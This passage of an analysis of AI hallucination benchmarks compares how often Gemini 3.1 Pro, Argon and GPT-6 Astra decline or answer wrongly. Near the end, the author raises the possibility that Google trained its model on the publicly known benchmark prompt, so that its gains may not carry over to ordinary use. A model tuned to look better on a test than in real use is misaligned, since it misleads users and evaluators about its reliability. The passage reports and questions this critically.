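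Argon may also have used its reasoning to check candidate answers. It averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. But more reasoning doesn't reliably help. In the September results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the Omniscience Index at its "high" setting and 43 at the next higher setting.

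Greater knowledge is a weak explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's steady accuracy. If the model had lost 9 to 15 right answers by declining, it would have had to learn almost exactly that many new ones in three months to offset the loss. This is possible, since Gemini 3 Pro gained 17 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would be quite a coincidence.

A change in knowledge is much more likely for Argon, because it came out seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a higher standard price, and Artificial Analysis found large gains on many other tests. If its knowledge did improve, the five-point fall in accuracy understates how many right answers it lost by declining more often. Suppose Argon would have got 60% right if it had answered as readily as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would then have lost 10 right answers per 100 questions, not five. It would also have avoided fewer wrong answers than the comparison suggests,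 because a model with more knowledge has fewer errors to avoid. The true ratio of wrong answers avoided to right answers lost could therefore have been well below three to one.

One could check the three-to-one estimate by using Epoch AI's instruction to make Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon guess at every AA-Omniscience question. If their accuracy were the same, the estimate would be about right. If Argon did better, the difference would show how much new knowledge had hidden the loss of correct answers from declining. The same test on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro would show whether accuracy stayed level because knowledge was unchanged.

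### Google's account and its limits

Google's public documents give little help in choosing between these explanations. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't identify any new training data that would explain the change. According to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google says Gemini 4 Neon continues the company's progress in curbing hallucinations and had the lowest rate yet in internal tests of Antigravity, Google's tool for coding agents. Such agents can often check their work against files or by running code, so this result is not evidence about closed-book recall.

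Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Neon one point ahead of Carbon on the Intelligence Index. It attributes the gain to small improvements in coding, visual reasoning and knowledge work by agents, and does not mention factual recall.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate also did not fall for every way of asking. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to decline, but Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of SimpleQA Verified questions when Epoch AI added no instruction. DeepSeek lists the model's accuracy on that test as 75.6%, which implies a hallucination rate of about 92%. The two tests use different questions, but the gap between 50% and 92% is large. Google may have trained the model to decline when invited more than to decline by default. The AA-Omniscience prompt had been public since November 2025, so Google could have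 trained the model on similar instructions. Users who ask a question without such an instruction may therefore see much less improvement than the benchmark suggests.
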